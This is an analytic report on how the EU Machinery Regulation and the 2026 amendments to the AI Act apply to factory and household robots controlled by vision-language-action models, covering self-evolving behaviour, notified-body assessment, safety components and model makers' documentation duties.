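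Conflicting instructions are normal when people share a home. According to Tsai and colleagues, current VLA models generally have no protected place for a standing rule. A maker can put "stay out of the study" at the start of the prompt, but nothing guarantees that the model will give it priority over what a guest says later. Tsai and colleagues propose giving the model two separate inputs, one for the task and one stating what must not happen, who made that rule and who may change it. Software outside the model would check any attempt to change the rule. If a guest then asked for a book from the study, the request would not override the rule against entering.

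### What open-world safety asks for

Tsai and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, call their goal open-world safety, meaning that a household robot should keep to its stated safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't do what someone asked. If it can't deliver a hot drink, for example, it should put the drink down away from people. Tsai and colleagues count this as a safe outcome, whereas an ordinary benchmark would record only a failed task.

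Tsai and colleagues' proposals address three weaknesses. The first is misunderstanding the scene, as with the lamp cord. If the robot can't see where the cord goes, it should look from another angle or ask before pulling. The second is forgetting what happened earlier. For example, a robot might wipe up paint with a dark cloth, be interrupted while rinsing it, and have to clean a white chair an hour later. They want the robot's memory to keep the cloth off-limits until there is evidence that this particular cloth is clean, and a record that rinsing had started would not be enough.

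The third weakness is that the robot may react too late. The large model that interprets the scene is slow, so a faster layer should be able to stop the arm or move it away without waiting for the model. That layer also needs enough information about the situation to choose a safe response, since stopping abruptly with a full cup of hot liquid might scald someone.

Tsai and colleagues' paper is useful mainly as a guide to what a maker should submit. A certifier can't accept it as evidence that any of this works, because they report no experiments of their own. They argue that each safety claim should name the outcome to prevent, the evidence and assumptions behind the claim, who can change or bypass the protection, and how the robot can still recover. Engineers already answer similar questions when they specify a light curtain.

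Certifiers could readily accept physical tests that change one thing at a time. A tester could leave the lamp and the pitcher in the same places, run the cord through the handle in half the trials, and record whether the pitcher moves. To support a claim that the robot fails in fewer than 1% of such cases, the maker would need about 300 trials with the cord through the handle and no failures. Testing this one hazard would take a few days. The result would apply to lamps and pitchers and, with less confidence, to other objects joined by a cord. A test of how the robot stops when carrying full and empty cups would be just as easy to interpret, and it resembles the stopping tests integrators already do.

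Simulation can cover far more cases, but certifiers should use the results differently. Tsai and colleagues suggest starting from real accidents and household tasks, changing the conditions, and concentrating on the variations that come closest to causing harm. They would also test tasks in sequence, so that a dirty cloth or a hot gripper carries over from one to the next. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't show how often the robot fails in ordinary use, because the search picks unusually dangerous cases. A certifier could reasonably ask for the list of failures and proof that the maker fixed them, but should not use the final pass rate to estimate the probability of injury.

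Tsai and colleagues also want an annual competition in which robots do household tasks under dangerous conditions in a controlled space. This would let buyers compare robots from different makers and might expose hazards their makers overlooked. The results would be weaker evidence for certification if developers could prepare for the same rooms every year.

A certifier can reject some safety claims without testing the model. A hot glass can look the same as a cold one, and robots in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a simulated competition in household tasks, receive only colour images, depth measurements and information about their own joints. A maker whose robot has the same sensors can't credibly claim that it will recognise a hot glass before handing it over. The maker could add a temperature sensor to the gripper and block the robot from handing over anything above a set temperature. A certifier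 could assess that function under ISO 13849-1.

For hazards without a suitable sensor, the maker's strongest option is to narrow what the robot does. It could sell the robot for laundry, tidying and carrying sealed containers, and block it from picking up blades, medicines and cleaning products. As in the gearbox cell, these limits should be built into the robot's design where possible, for instance with a gripper too weak to lift a full pan. A certifier could test this robot against a finite list. The restriction would sacrifice more usefulness than the menu of instructions did in the gearbox factory, because the family bought the robot to do whatever they asked.

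## The EU Machinery Regulation and the robot with no fixed task

EU law may soon give the maker of the family's robot less choice about such restrictions. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and, unlike the Machinery Directive it replaces, has rules for machines that learn. Legislators seem to have had fairly predictable machines in mind. In the preamble, the European Union describes advanced machinery as working on "defined tasks and in structured environments" while learning new actions, and expects later machines to cope with places such as construction sites. The first description fits the gearbox arm with its VLA model well, but not the family's robot.

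### A machine for a specific application

The European Union defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, that have a drive system and are joined together "for a specific application". Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, compares this with ISO's definition of a robot and concludes that robots will normally count as machinery. The comparison rests mainly on the drive system and moving parts, which a general-purpose robot has. But such a robot may not have a "specific application", which the preamble explains as "the well-defined operations for which the product is designed". A robot that accepts any request arguably has no such operations, so its maker might claim that it isn't machinery.

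That claim would probably fail. The nearest alternative is partly completed machinery, which must be unable to perform a specific application by itself and intended by its maker only for building into other machinery or equipment. A bare arm with no gripper meets both conditions. The family's robot works as soon as they unpack it, so it meets neither in any ordinary sense. If it belonged to neither category, the law would not cover it because it could do too many things. A court would more likely decide that a robot able to fold laundry and load a dishwasher has several specific applications.

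Robots sold without a model are harder to classify. A machine still counts as machinery if it lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw, but according to the preamble, the conformity assessment must cover that software. A humanoid's maker could therefore let customers download a model it has chosen and assessed, but it would have to certify the complete robot. If customers can install any model they like, the maker can't have assessed it, so the robot doesn't seem to fit this category. It doesn't look like partly completed machinery either, because installing a model is hardly the same as building the robot into something else.

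The manufacturer is whoever makes the machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. A factory that buys a humanoid as an open platform and installs a model on it could therefore become the manufacturer without selling anything. An importer or distributor that puts its own name on the robot also becomes the manufacturer, as does a company that substantially modifies it.

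| What a company supplies | Likely status | Who certifies the working robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arm with no gripper or task | Partly completed machinery | The integrator |
| Home robot with its model installed | Machinery, unless it is a household appliance | The company whose name is on it |
| Humanoid that lacks only a model its maker has assessed | Machinery | The humanoid's maker |
| Humanoid for any model the buyer chooses | Unclear | Probably whoever installs the model |
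| A VLA model alone | Probably outside the Regulation | The robot's manufacturer |

The last row would benefit Google DeepMind. Model weights aren't machinery because they have no moving parts, and the Regulation treats software as a product only if it is a safety component. A safety component performs a safety function, is sold separately, endangers people if it fails, and is generally not needed for the machine to work. A robot can't do anything useful without its VLA model, so the model doesn't qualify. The robot's manufacturer is therefore responsible for the model's behaviour under the Regulation, even if it has never seen the training data.

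### The household appliance exclusion

The Regulation does not apply to household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the Low Voltage Directive, which covers most mains-powered goods, or the Radio Equipment Directive. The preamble gives a washing machine with Wi-Fi as an example. The family's robot is for domestic use and almost certainly has Wi-Fi, so it is exempt if it counts as an appliance, a word the Regulation doesn't define.

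The argument for treating a home humanoid as machinery is stronger than the argument for treating it as a household appliance, though a single-purpose floor-cleaning robot is probably an appliance. A maker could argue that a humanoid does the same work as a dishwasher and a vacuum cleaner. But an appliance usually does one kind of job, and a washing machine's main moving parts are behind a locked door, while a home robot moves its arms in the same space as the family. The Regulation also still covers electrically operated furniture, such as adjustable beds, which can trap someone in their moving parts. It would be odd for legislators to keep a motorised bed under machinery law and leave out a humanoid that can lift belongings over a person's head.

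If a court took the other view, none of the Regulation's rules on learning would apply to the family's robot. A robot working near toddlers would be subject to lighter machinery rules than a robot arm working near trained adults. The exclusion would matter less to a maker that also sells to care homes, because use in a care home is probably not domestic. The maker would have to comply for those customers and could sell families the same robot.

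The regulation excludes laboratory robots only if they were specially designed and built for research and for temporary use in a laboratory. A trial like Neuromeka's, on a working production line, would not qualify in Europe, however experimental the software.

### What "self-evolving behaviour" means

Many of the rules on learning apply only to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The Regulation doesn't define this phrase either. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after sale, while on a broad reading it also covers models that learned during development and then stayed frozen, like the checkpoint in the gearbox cell.

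Mahler takes the phrase to mean self-learning. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries different actions and might, for instance, get better at avoiding obstacles. He worries that the robot could teach itself behaviour that the original risk assessment did not cover. The Regulation gives this reading some support. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its lifecycle, and it mentions a machine's "learning phase" among the times when its settings might change. The ordinary meaning of "evolve" also fits this reading, since it does not describe a model whose weights are fixed.

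Intertek (2025) sets out both readings and prefers the broad one. It argues that the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the learning itself, whenever it happened, so the phrase covers frozen neural networks and systems adapted from foundation models. The law firm Gowling WLG takes the same position in *UK machinery legislation*, saying that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need a notified body. Intertek sells testing and AI assurance, so the broad reading would bring it business, but its argument fits the preamble, where legislators justified the stricter rules by citing data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network depends on its training data just as much as one that is still learning, and is just as hard to inspect.

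Another passage in the preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions" from third-party assessment. Each side can cite this passage, because a frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it to execute certain functions the way an engineer programs a light curtain.

Although the wording favours the narrow reading, the Regulation's purpose favours the broad one. The best additional argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one would cover very few systems. Few engineers would let a safety function change itself while people are nearby, and the Regulation separately forbids learned changes that could create a hazard. Legislators seem unlikely to have added two categories to the list of riskiest products for systems that hardly anyone builds.

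A general-purpose controller can also change its behaviour while its weights stay frozen. Suppose the family's robot keeps written notes and reads them before each task. In March it notes that the grandfather likes his tea very hot, and from then on it serves him scalding tea. Its weights are the same as in January, but what it learned after sale has made it more dangerous. Such a robot might count as partially self-evolving even on the narrow reading.

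### A defined task and movement space

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III sets the essential health and safety requirements for control systems. It says the controller of a self-evolving machine must not cause "actions beyond its defined task and movement space". On the narrow reading, this limit would not apply to a robot with a frozen model. But the section also requires that errors in any machine's control logic do not lead to hazardous situations. The gearbox cell can meet that requirement because the scanner and speed limits contain the VLA model's mistakes. The family's robot has no equivalent safeguard when it mistakes one bottle for another.

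A robot's movement space is easier to limit than its task, since a safety controller can keep an arm within set bounds and a mobile robot can have a map of permitted rooms. Mahler describes a further rule that autonomous mobile machinery must either stay in a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the risk assessment. He suggests that a hospital could confine a transport robot to the pharmacy and laboratory wings, while a robot in the public corridors would need to detect people.

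Mahler also sees the lack of a fixed task as a problem. The user, not the manufacturer, typically decides what such a robot does and where, and both change from one command to the next. A software update or a new hand can give the robot new abilities. Mahler leaves the solution to future standards.

The text doesn't limit how broadly a maker can define the task, so a maker could define it as "household chores" and argue that its robot never goes beyond the definition. But that would make the rule too easy to comply with.

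A limit has to exclude some action that the robot could otherwise take, and an engineer has to be able to build a controller that respects it. One way to test a definition is to ask whether it permits a particular action, such as bringing a bread knife to a four-year-old. The broad definition does, because fetching a knife is a household chore. If the maker instead wrote "carrying objects of up to 3 kg between mapped rooms, except blades, medicines, cleaning products and anything hotter than 50°C", the definition would clearly exclude it. A controller can enforce the limits on weight, place and temperature using ordinary sensors, but the robot still needs some way to recognise a blade.

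A broad definition would also make the risk assessment almost impossible to finish, because the maker would have to identify the hazards of every household chore.

Some semantic hazards remain even with a precise definition. If the gearbox arm balances a box of fasteners on the edge of the pallet, it is still stacking boxes inside its movement space. The general duty to prevent hazardous errors covers this case better than the limit on tasks does.

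The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every one of its objectives, but the machine must still come as close as possible. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), industry groups relied on this principle in discussing a new rule on overhead power lines. Makers of humanoids may need it too. Annex III requires machines to be stable enough not to fall during any action, with anchorage if their shape doesn't make them stable, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A walking robot such as Digit can't fully meet either requirement. The principle is a much weaker excuse for leaving a robot's task undefined, because the manufacturer can already write a narrower definition.

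### Settings, records and explanations

Section 1.2.1 also requires the control system to prevent changes to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation. This covers changes made by the machine or its operators, including during learning. "Operator" means anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, cleans or moves the machine, which in a family home could be almost everybody. If a guest can override a rule against carrying knives by talking to the robot, the maker has probably broken this requirement. Tsai and colleagues propose a separate input for safety rules, which would be one way to comply. The requirement applies to every control system, so it doesn't depend on the meaning of "self-evolving".

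The regulation requires every machine to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years. A self-evolving machine must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. Neither duty clearly covers the task controller's decisions. If the gearbox arm puts a hot part among the finished ones and someone burns her hand, the records could show that the scanner and speed monitor worked properly, but they would not have to show which instruction the arm received or what its cameras captured.

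Where a learned system does perform a safety function, the records could be large and intrusive. Suppose a separate model in the family's robot checks an image for danger every three seconds, four hours a day. At 200 kilobytes per image, a year of images would take up about 350 gigabytes and show the inside of the family's home. The Regulation doesn't say that the maker must keep the images, but without them an authority couldn't tell whether the model had failed to detect a knife. Mahler points out that EU data protection law limits how long companies may keep personal data, and that the Machinery Regulation's recording rule doesn't mention this limit.

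An authority would also have difficulty examining the model itself. It can require source code, but the Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language that people can understand. A model's checkpoint is a file of numbers, so it doesn't fit that definition. The authority can still demand any other information it needs to check conformity, so it would probably rely on the maker's test results.

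Self-evolving machines must also, where relevant, respond appropriately to people and tell operators what they will do and why. A VLA model can't do this alone, but a robot with a planner such as ER 2 could say "I am taking the pan to the sink" before it moves. An assessor could check the announcement against what the robot does next. Checking the reason is much harder, because one model may write the explanation while another moves the arm, and HazardArena showed that the two can respond differently to the same danger.

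The duty to explain is part of the ergonomics rules, which are meant to reduce strain on operators, so a short and accurate announcement may be enough. Mahler notes that the robot has to communicate its planned actions only to operators, while it must respond appropriately to people in general. A visitor in a narrow hallway may have a greater need to know which way the robot is about to turn than its owner in the next room.

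Finally, the manufacturer has to assess hazards from changes it can foresee at the time of sale. These include the intended evolution of a self-evolving machine and, according to the preamble, planned software updates. A company that builds a robot on a model like Gemini Robotics 2 can foresee updates. It can't test future versions of the model, but it can assess limits that will hold for all of them, such as a maximum speed or a gripper too weak to lift a full pan.

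### When a notified body has to check the robot

Manufacturers may certify most machinery themselves, and robots as such are not among the exceptions listed in Annex I. Part A of that list, where a notified body is compulsory, covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. It also covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine instead of buying them separately. In that case, the notified body assesses only the learned safety system.

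Both entries apply only if the model performs a safety function. The VLA model in the gearbox cell doesn't, because a conventional scanner and speed monitor protect the workers. The integrator can therefore self-certify the cell, even if frozen models count as self-evolving and the model chooses among thousands of tasks.

| What the learned model does | If only learning after sale counts | If frozen models count too |
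|---|---|---|
| Frozen, controls the task | Self-certification | Self-certification, with the limit on task and movement |
| Frozen, performs a safety function | Usually self-certification | Notified body |
| Keeps learning, controls the task | Self-certification, with the limit on task and movement | Self-certification, with the limit on task and movement |
| Keeps learning, performs a safety function | Notified body | Notified body |

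The disputed phrase matters most for a frozen model that performs a safety function, such as a neural network that detects people. If a company sells the detector separately, the detector may need assessment by a notified body on either reading. Like the light curtain, it would be in Part B of the list, so its seller could certify it without a notified body only by following harmonised standards. The Commission confirmed to its expert group in April 2025 that a late standard doesn't exempt manufacturers from third-party assessment. But if a robot maker develops the detector for its own robot, as Agility could with the one in Digit 5, there is no separate product to put in Part B. On the narrow reading, that maker could certify the detector without a notified body.

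Learned models are harder to keep out of the safety functions in home robots. The Regulation defines a safety function broadly, as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If a maker trains its VLA model to refuse dangerous tasks, as in HazardArena, and relies on this in its risk assessment, refusal looks like a safety function. The same weights would then control both the task and the safety function, so a notified body could hardly assess one without the other. The maker could leave the refusals out of its risk assessment by calling them a convenience, but it would then have to show that the robot is safe enough without them.

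A separate model that checks each instruction would be easier to assess. If another company sold that model as an add-on, it would probably be a safety component, and on the broad reading its seller would need to have a notified body assess it.

The broad reading could also discourage some useful safeguards. A camera model that stops the gearbox arm when it detects a blade arguably performs a safety function. An integrator who could previously certify the installation alone would then need a notified body for that part, so some integrators would leave the camera out.

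The Commission could instead add general-purpose robots to Part A. It would first have to find a serious inherent risk, based on the probability and severity of harm, and then give one further reason, such as missing harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both of these reasons seem to apply to general-purpose robots. Evidence of serious risk will be harder to find, because the assessment draws on accident data for at least the previous four years and few of these robots have been in use that long. The data might also leave out injuries at home, including children's. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) records that a study of machinery accidents relies mainly on workplace data, because data from the European Injury Database, which includes accidents elsewhere, was incompatible.

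### The Commission's unfinished guide

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and its expert group agreed in April 2026 that AI and cybersecurity should be the main focus. The group endorsed the first four chapters on 5 November 2026, as reported in IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The cybersecurity chapter explains parts of section 1.2.1, including the five-year log, but not the limit on task and movement space.

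The guide's chapter on AI safety functions is not ready. In November 2025 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which is drafting the guide, reported that few experts were sending proposals and that it expected first drafts by February 2026. According to IBF Solutions, the group had still not fully approved the draft on AI by October 2026, and the text on autonomous mobile machines was also unfinished. IBF Solutions also reports that industry representatives have asked to delay the two Part A entries on machine learning. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left both entries in place and requires the Commission to add further AI requirements that will apply by 2 August 2028.

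Harmonised standards are of little help so far. The Commission requested standards for AI safety features in January 2025, but three months later the representative of the European standards bodies said he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and that few machines seemed to use AI for safety. By April 2026 the standards bodies had nearly finished checking about 670 existing standards against the Regulation, and the Commission planned to restrict the legal effect of some that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. The gearbox integrator could then follow the European version of ISO 10218 and still have to argue separately that the VLA model stays within its task. France also told the expert group that the draft successor to ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, appears incompatible with the Regulation because it would allow alternatives to physical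 guards where these are impractical.

The guide will not be binding when it appears. Only the Court of Justice can settle what "self-evolving behaviour" means, and it has to wait for a case, perhaps one in which an authority has ordered a robot off the market. Until then, a robot maker that itself certifies a person detector that is frozen after training risks having to recall every robot it has sold if the court adopts the broad reading. Hiring a notified body unnecessarily would lose the maker only the fee and some months.

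## How the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act treat AI in machinery

Whether a robot needs a notified body also affects which AI rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. AI that controls or protects a product is normally high-risk only if the law for that product requires outside assessment. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which kept this test but moved the duties for high-risk AI in machines into the Machinery Regulation.

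### From Section A to Section B

Under the original Act, a company that sells a high-risk AI system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, and keep technical documents and logs. People must be able to oversee the system, and the company must show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The company must also have a quality management system, monitor the AI system after sale, and report serious incidents.

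Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts, toys and radio equipment, these duties apply directly, on top of the product law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and the EU puts matching requirements into the product law instead. (The two sections are unrelated to Parts A and B of the Machinery Regulation's list of riskier products.) Machinery started in Section A, so from August 2027 the maker of a machine-learned person detector would have had to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation.

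The amendment moved machinery to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect all the duties described above and apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, and either can extend that period by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the final text by about the start of April 2028. Manufacturers would need to see the text much earlier to design robots that comply with it.

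### Is the controller a safety component?

An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the machine or a regulated product itself, and if that machine or product needs third-party assessment.

Under the amended definition, a component is a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera model that stops the gearbox arm when someone approaches would qualify this way, but the VLA model that decides which housing to lift next would not. A component also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people or property, whatever its maker intended.

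Two new paragraphs seem to pull in opposite directions for a VLA controller. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of things like automation, convenience and performance optimisation. The gearbox integrator could say that automation is all its VLA model does. But Article 6(1b) begins with "notwithstanding paragraph 1a" and brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Article 6(1b) therefore wins, and the exclusion helps only when the AI can fail without putting anyone in danger. (Article 6(1b) doesn't mention property, so a controller that could break vases but not hurt people might still escape.)

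The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) help show how an authority might apply this. The Commission published them in May, before the amendment was final, but they already divide safety components by purpose and by the consequences of failure. Lane assistance in a car can be a safety component even if the carmaker intends it only to make driving more pleasant, because it could steer the car into a collision. Software that makes a gas boiler more efficient also qualifies if the boiler's design allows a software failure to produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion.

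The boiler example suggests that other safeguards in the product count. In the gearbox cell, the scanner and speed limits stop the arm from hitting anyone, but the model could still put a hot part among the finished ones. If the integrator also installs the menu of tested instructions and the feeder that delivers only listed parts, it can reasonably argue that no failure of the model would endanger the workers. The maker of the family's robot cannot argue this, because its model could pour boiling water next to a child.

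That maker might instead make the weak argument that a robot that brings a four-year-old the bread knife she asked for has not malfunctioned, since it did what it was told. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs and misclassifications that lead to hazardous decisions as failures, and a maker that sells a robot for family homes can easily foresee the request.

### Does the machine need outside assessment?

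Robots as a category are not on the Machinery Regulation's list of riskier products, so the integrator can self-certify the gearbox cell. The second condition is therefore not met, and the VLA controller is not classed as high-risk, however dangerous its mistakes are. The same is true of the family's robot if it counts as machinery, unless a learned model also performs one of its safety functions.

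Many learned safety functions, by contrast, are on the list. The European Commission's draft treats every listed product as meeting the second condition, even a Part B product that its maker may certify itself. A learned person detector sold separately would therefore be high-risk whether or not a frozen model counts as "self-evolving". If a robot maker builds the detector into its own robot, the classification depends on how that disputed term is interpreted.

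| AI system | Safety component? | Outside assessment? | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA model in the gearbox cell | Depends on the other safeguards | No | No |
| VLA model in a home robot that counts as machinery | Yes | No | No |
| The same model, if the maker relies on its trained refusals for safety | Yes | Yes, if frozen models count as self-evolving | Probably, on that reading |
| Frozen person detector built into a robot by its maker | Yes | Yes, if frozen models count as self-evolving | Yes, on that reading |
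| Learned person detector sold separately | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VLA model in a home robot regulated as radio equipment | Yes | Not for safety | No |

Under the test, relying on trained refusals in a risk assessment may make the whole VLA model high-risk, which gives makers another reason not to rely on them.

An integrator that adds its own learned detector to the gearbox cell faces a similar uncertainty. If frozen models count as self-evolving, a notified body must assess the detector. A strict authority might then conclude that the cell meets the second condition, which would make any other AI safety component in it, possibly including the VLA controller, high-risk too. The better view is that only the detector is high-risk, because it is the only part the notified body would assess.

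The gearbox cell's VLA model would have been outside the high-risk rules even if machinery had stayed in Section A instead of moving to Section B, because the high-risk test applies to products in both sections.

### A home robot regulated as radio equipment

If a court decided that the family's robot was a household appliance, the Radio Equipment Directive would probably apply instead of the Machinery Regulation. That directive is still in Section A, so if the robot's controller were high-risk, the full set of AI Act duties would apply directly from August 2028.

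The controller is a safety component, for the same reason as before. But the Radio Equipment Directive lets makers assess the safety of their own products, and the European Commission notes that they can do this without following harmonised standards. A maker may still need a notified body for other reasons, for instance if its robot uses radio frequencies in a way that no harmonised standard covers.

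Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition if it needs outside assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with other radio signals. This is sensible, since a robot's radio chip does not affect whether its AI is dangerous. But it leaves the family's robot outside the high-risk rules under either product law.

The result is odd when compared with the treatment of toys. Under the EU's new toy safety law, a toy is high-risk if it has an AI safety component and belongs to a category that requires third-party assessment. A small toy robot could therefore be subject to stricter AI rules than a humanoid that carries pans around the same kitchen. According to the draft guidelines, the AI Act builds on each product law's own ranking of risks and does not change it. That works for lifts, which legislators have regulated as dangerous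 machines for decades, but they were not ranking the risks of robot arms when they wrote the 2014 Radio Equipment Directive.

### What the model's maker owes the robot builder

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' systems. These duties apply whether or not the robot's controller is high-risk. They took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

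Google's Gemini models are a standard example of general-purpose models, so the duties almost certainly apply to Gemini 3.5 Flash, on which Google built the planner ER 2. They may not apply to the VLA model that moves the robot. That model performs many different tasks on three robot bodies, but it succeeded less than half the time on several tasks, so Google could argue that it doesn't perform them "competently".

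The maker of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do. The documentation must cover at least the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, inputs and outputs, general design and training data, and how it works with outside hardware and software. An integrator could use the intended tasks and acceptable uses to start a list of foreseeable misuse. But the minimum doesn't include how often the model fails at each task or what happens when it does, which the integrator needs to know to estimate risk. Makers of free, open-source models don't have to provide this documentation unless their model poses a systemic risk.

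Makers of the most capable models have further duties to address systemic risks, which are large-scale harms those models could cause. Many of these makers follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the part of the code on who is responsible for risk. Under the code, a model maker must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors how they are managed, and who provides assurance that this management works. All of these people work for the model maker. Their work might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but an integrator is unlikely to learn from it how often a robot's gripper drops a hot pan.

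The amended Article 25 comes much closer to what a robot builder needs. If one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the system's original provider must disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing and validation. A company that supplies an AI model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

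Robot builders will get little benefit from Article 25. It no longer applies to AI in machinery, and it isn't one of the articles the Commission must carry over. The Commission couldn't easily add it on its own initiative, because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machines, and Google would not be the machine's manufacturer. Even if Article 25 did apply, it wouldn't cover the VLA controller in the gearbox cell, because the controller isn't high-risk.

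For products still in Section A, a supplier can also avoid the duty to disclose failure modes by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on using ER 2 for safety-critical work might meet this condition.

A robot builder therefore has to get failure data and test access by contract. A carmaker ordering thousands of robots could probably insist on both, but a small integrator that uses ER 2 over the internet will usually have to accept Google's standard terms. An injured person cannot claim damages for a breach of any of these duties, and the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, so she would have to rely mainly on product liability law.

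Supervision is also split. According to Inside Privacy, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not those in products such as machinery. If Google sold a robot run by its own model, a national authority would supervise the robot and the AI Office would supervise the model. After an accident, the two would have to share information to work out what went wrong.

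### Between January 2027 and August 2028

The Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months before the Commission's AI requirements have to.

| Duty | From 20 January 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, including those for self-evolving machines | Apply | Apply |
| Notified body for self-evolving safety functions that use machine learning | Compulsory | Compulsory |
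| AI Act requirements on training data, human oversight, quality management and incident reports | Do not apply to machinery | Apply to high-risk AI through the delegated acts |
| Model maker's documentation for companies that build on its model | Applies | Applies |

The gearbox integrator's duties won't change much in August 2028, because its VLA controller isn't high-risk. A company that makes learned person detectors has more to plan for. If it already has a certificate under the old Machinery Directive, the certificate stays valid until its expiry date, but the detector must also meet the new requirements. The European Commission told its machinery expert group in April 2026 that such a company can get a supplementary certificate covering only AI safety, cybersecurity or both, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment. The company may then need to revise its technical file in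 2028 to cover matters such as the quality of its training data.

The amendment includes a temporary measure for companies in this position. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a high-risk system that follows the AI Act's own standards gets the presumption of conformity. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-risk body, presents this as a way to cover the period before the delegated acts. Read literally, the measure does little in that period, because the presumption covers Annex III's requirements for high-risk AI, which the Commission hasn't written yet. It will be more useful after August 2028 if the machinery standards are late.

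Manufacturers also have few AI Act standards to follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research reports that they had published only one of the Act's harmonised standards by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, so it can help a company organise its testing, but it doesn't set a limit on how often a detector may miss a person. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to also consider the latest science to limit their liability.

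Companies could use these months to collect evidence. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of high-risk machinery AI in real conditions, if they first adopt detailed rules and notify the Commission. A maker of person detectors could then test them in working warehouses while still relying on certified scanners to stop the robots. The tests would include some of the unusual lighting and clothing that laboratory tests miss, though they wouldn't quickly produce three million hours of data.

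### One rulebook or two

The argument for the change is that machine makers should not have to follow two laws on the same hazard. In the amendment, the European Union cites possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of machinery. The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

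DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a trade association for digital industries, says the change ends double conformity assessment and saves a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE had led a letter on the subject, which more than 50 associations signed. The lasting saving will probably be smaller, because companies with high-risk systems will have to meet most of the same requirements once the delegated acts apply.

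The claim about double assessment is also too strong, because the AI requirements for Section A products are part of the assessment those products already need, and companies can add AI risks to their existing risk and quality management. Trade unions made this point repeatedly. In a letter to the member of Parliament leading the negotiations, industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, called the move unnecessary because the Act already had ways to prevent duplication. It also asked for evidence that Section A placed a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

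A better argument for sectoral rules is that machinery experts can adapt general requirements to the way machines cause injuries. The AI Act's human oversight requirement has to work for both robots and software that screens job applicants. A recruiter can take an hour to review a rejected application, but a worker can't correct the gearbox arm in the fraction of a second before it hits her. For that hazard, the Commission could require an automatic stop with a stated performance level.

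The unions mainly worry that protection will be weaker or arrive late. *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, a Social Europe article from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can find out why the system failed because it kept no record. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific duties on AI, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law.

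They are right about standards, but the forklift would be more regulated than they suggest. If its braking system counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation will require a notified body to assess the system and the manufacturer to record data on the system's safety decisions. The missing duties cover matters such as training data and incident reports. ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI braking. The adopted text makes this unlikely, because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injuries and its failure would endanger people.

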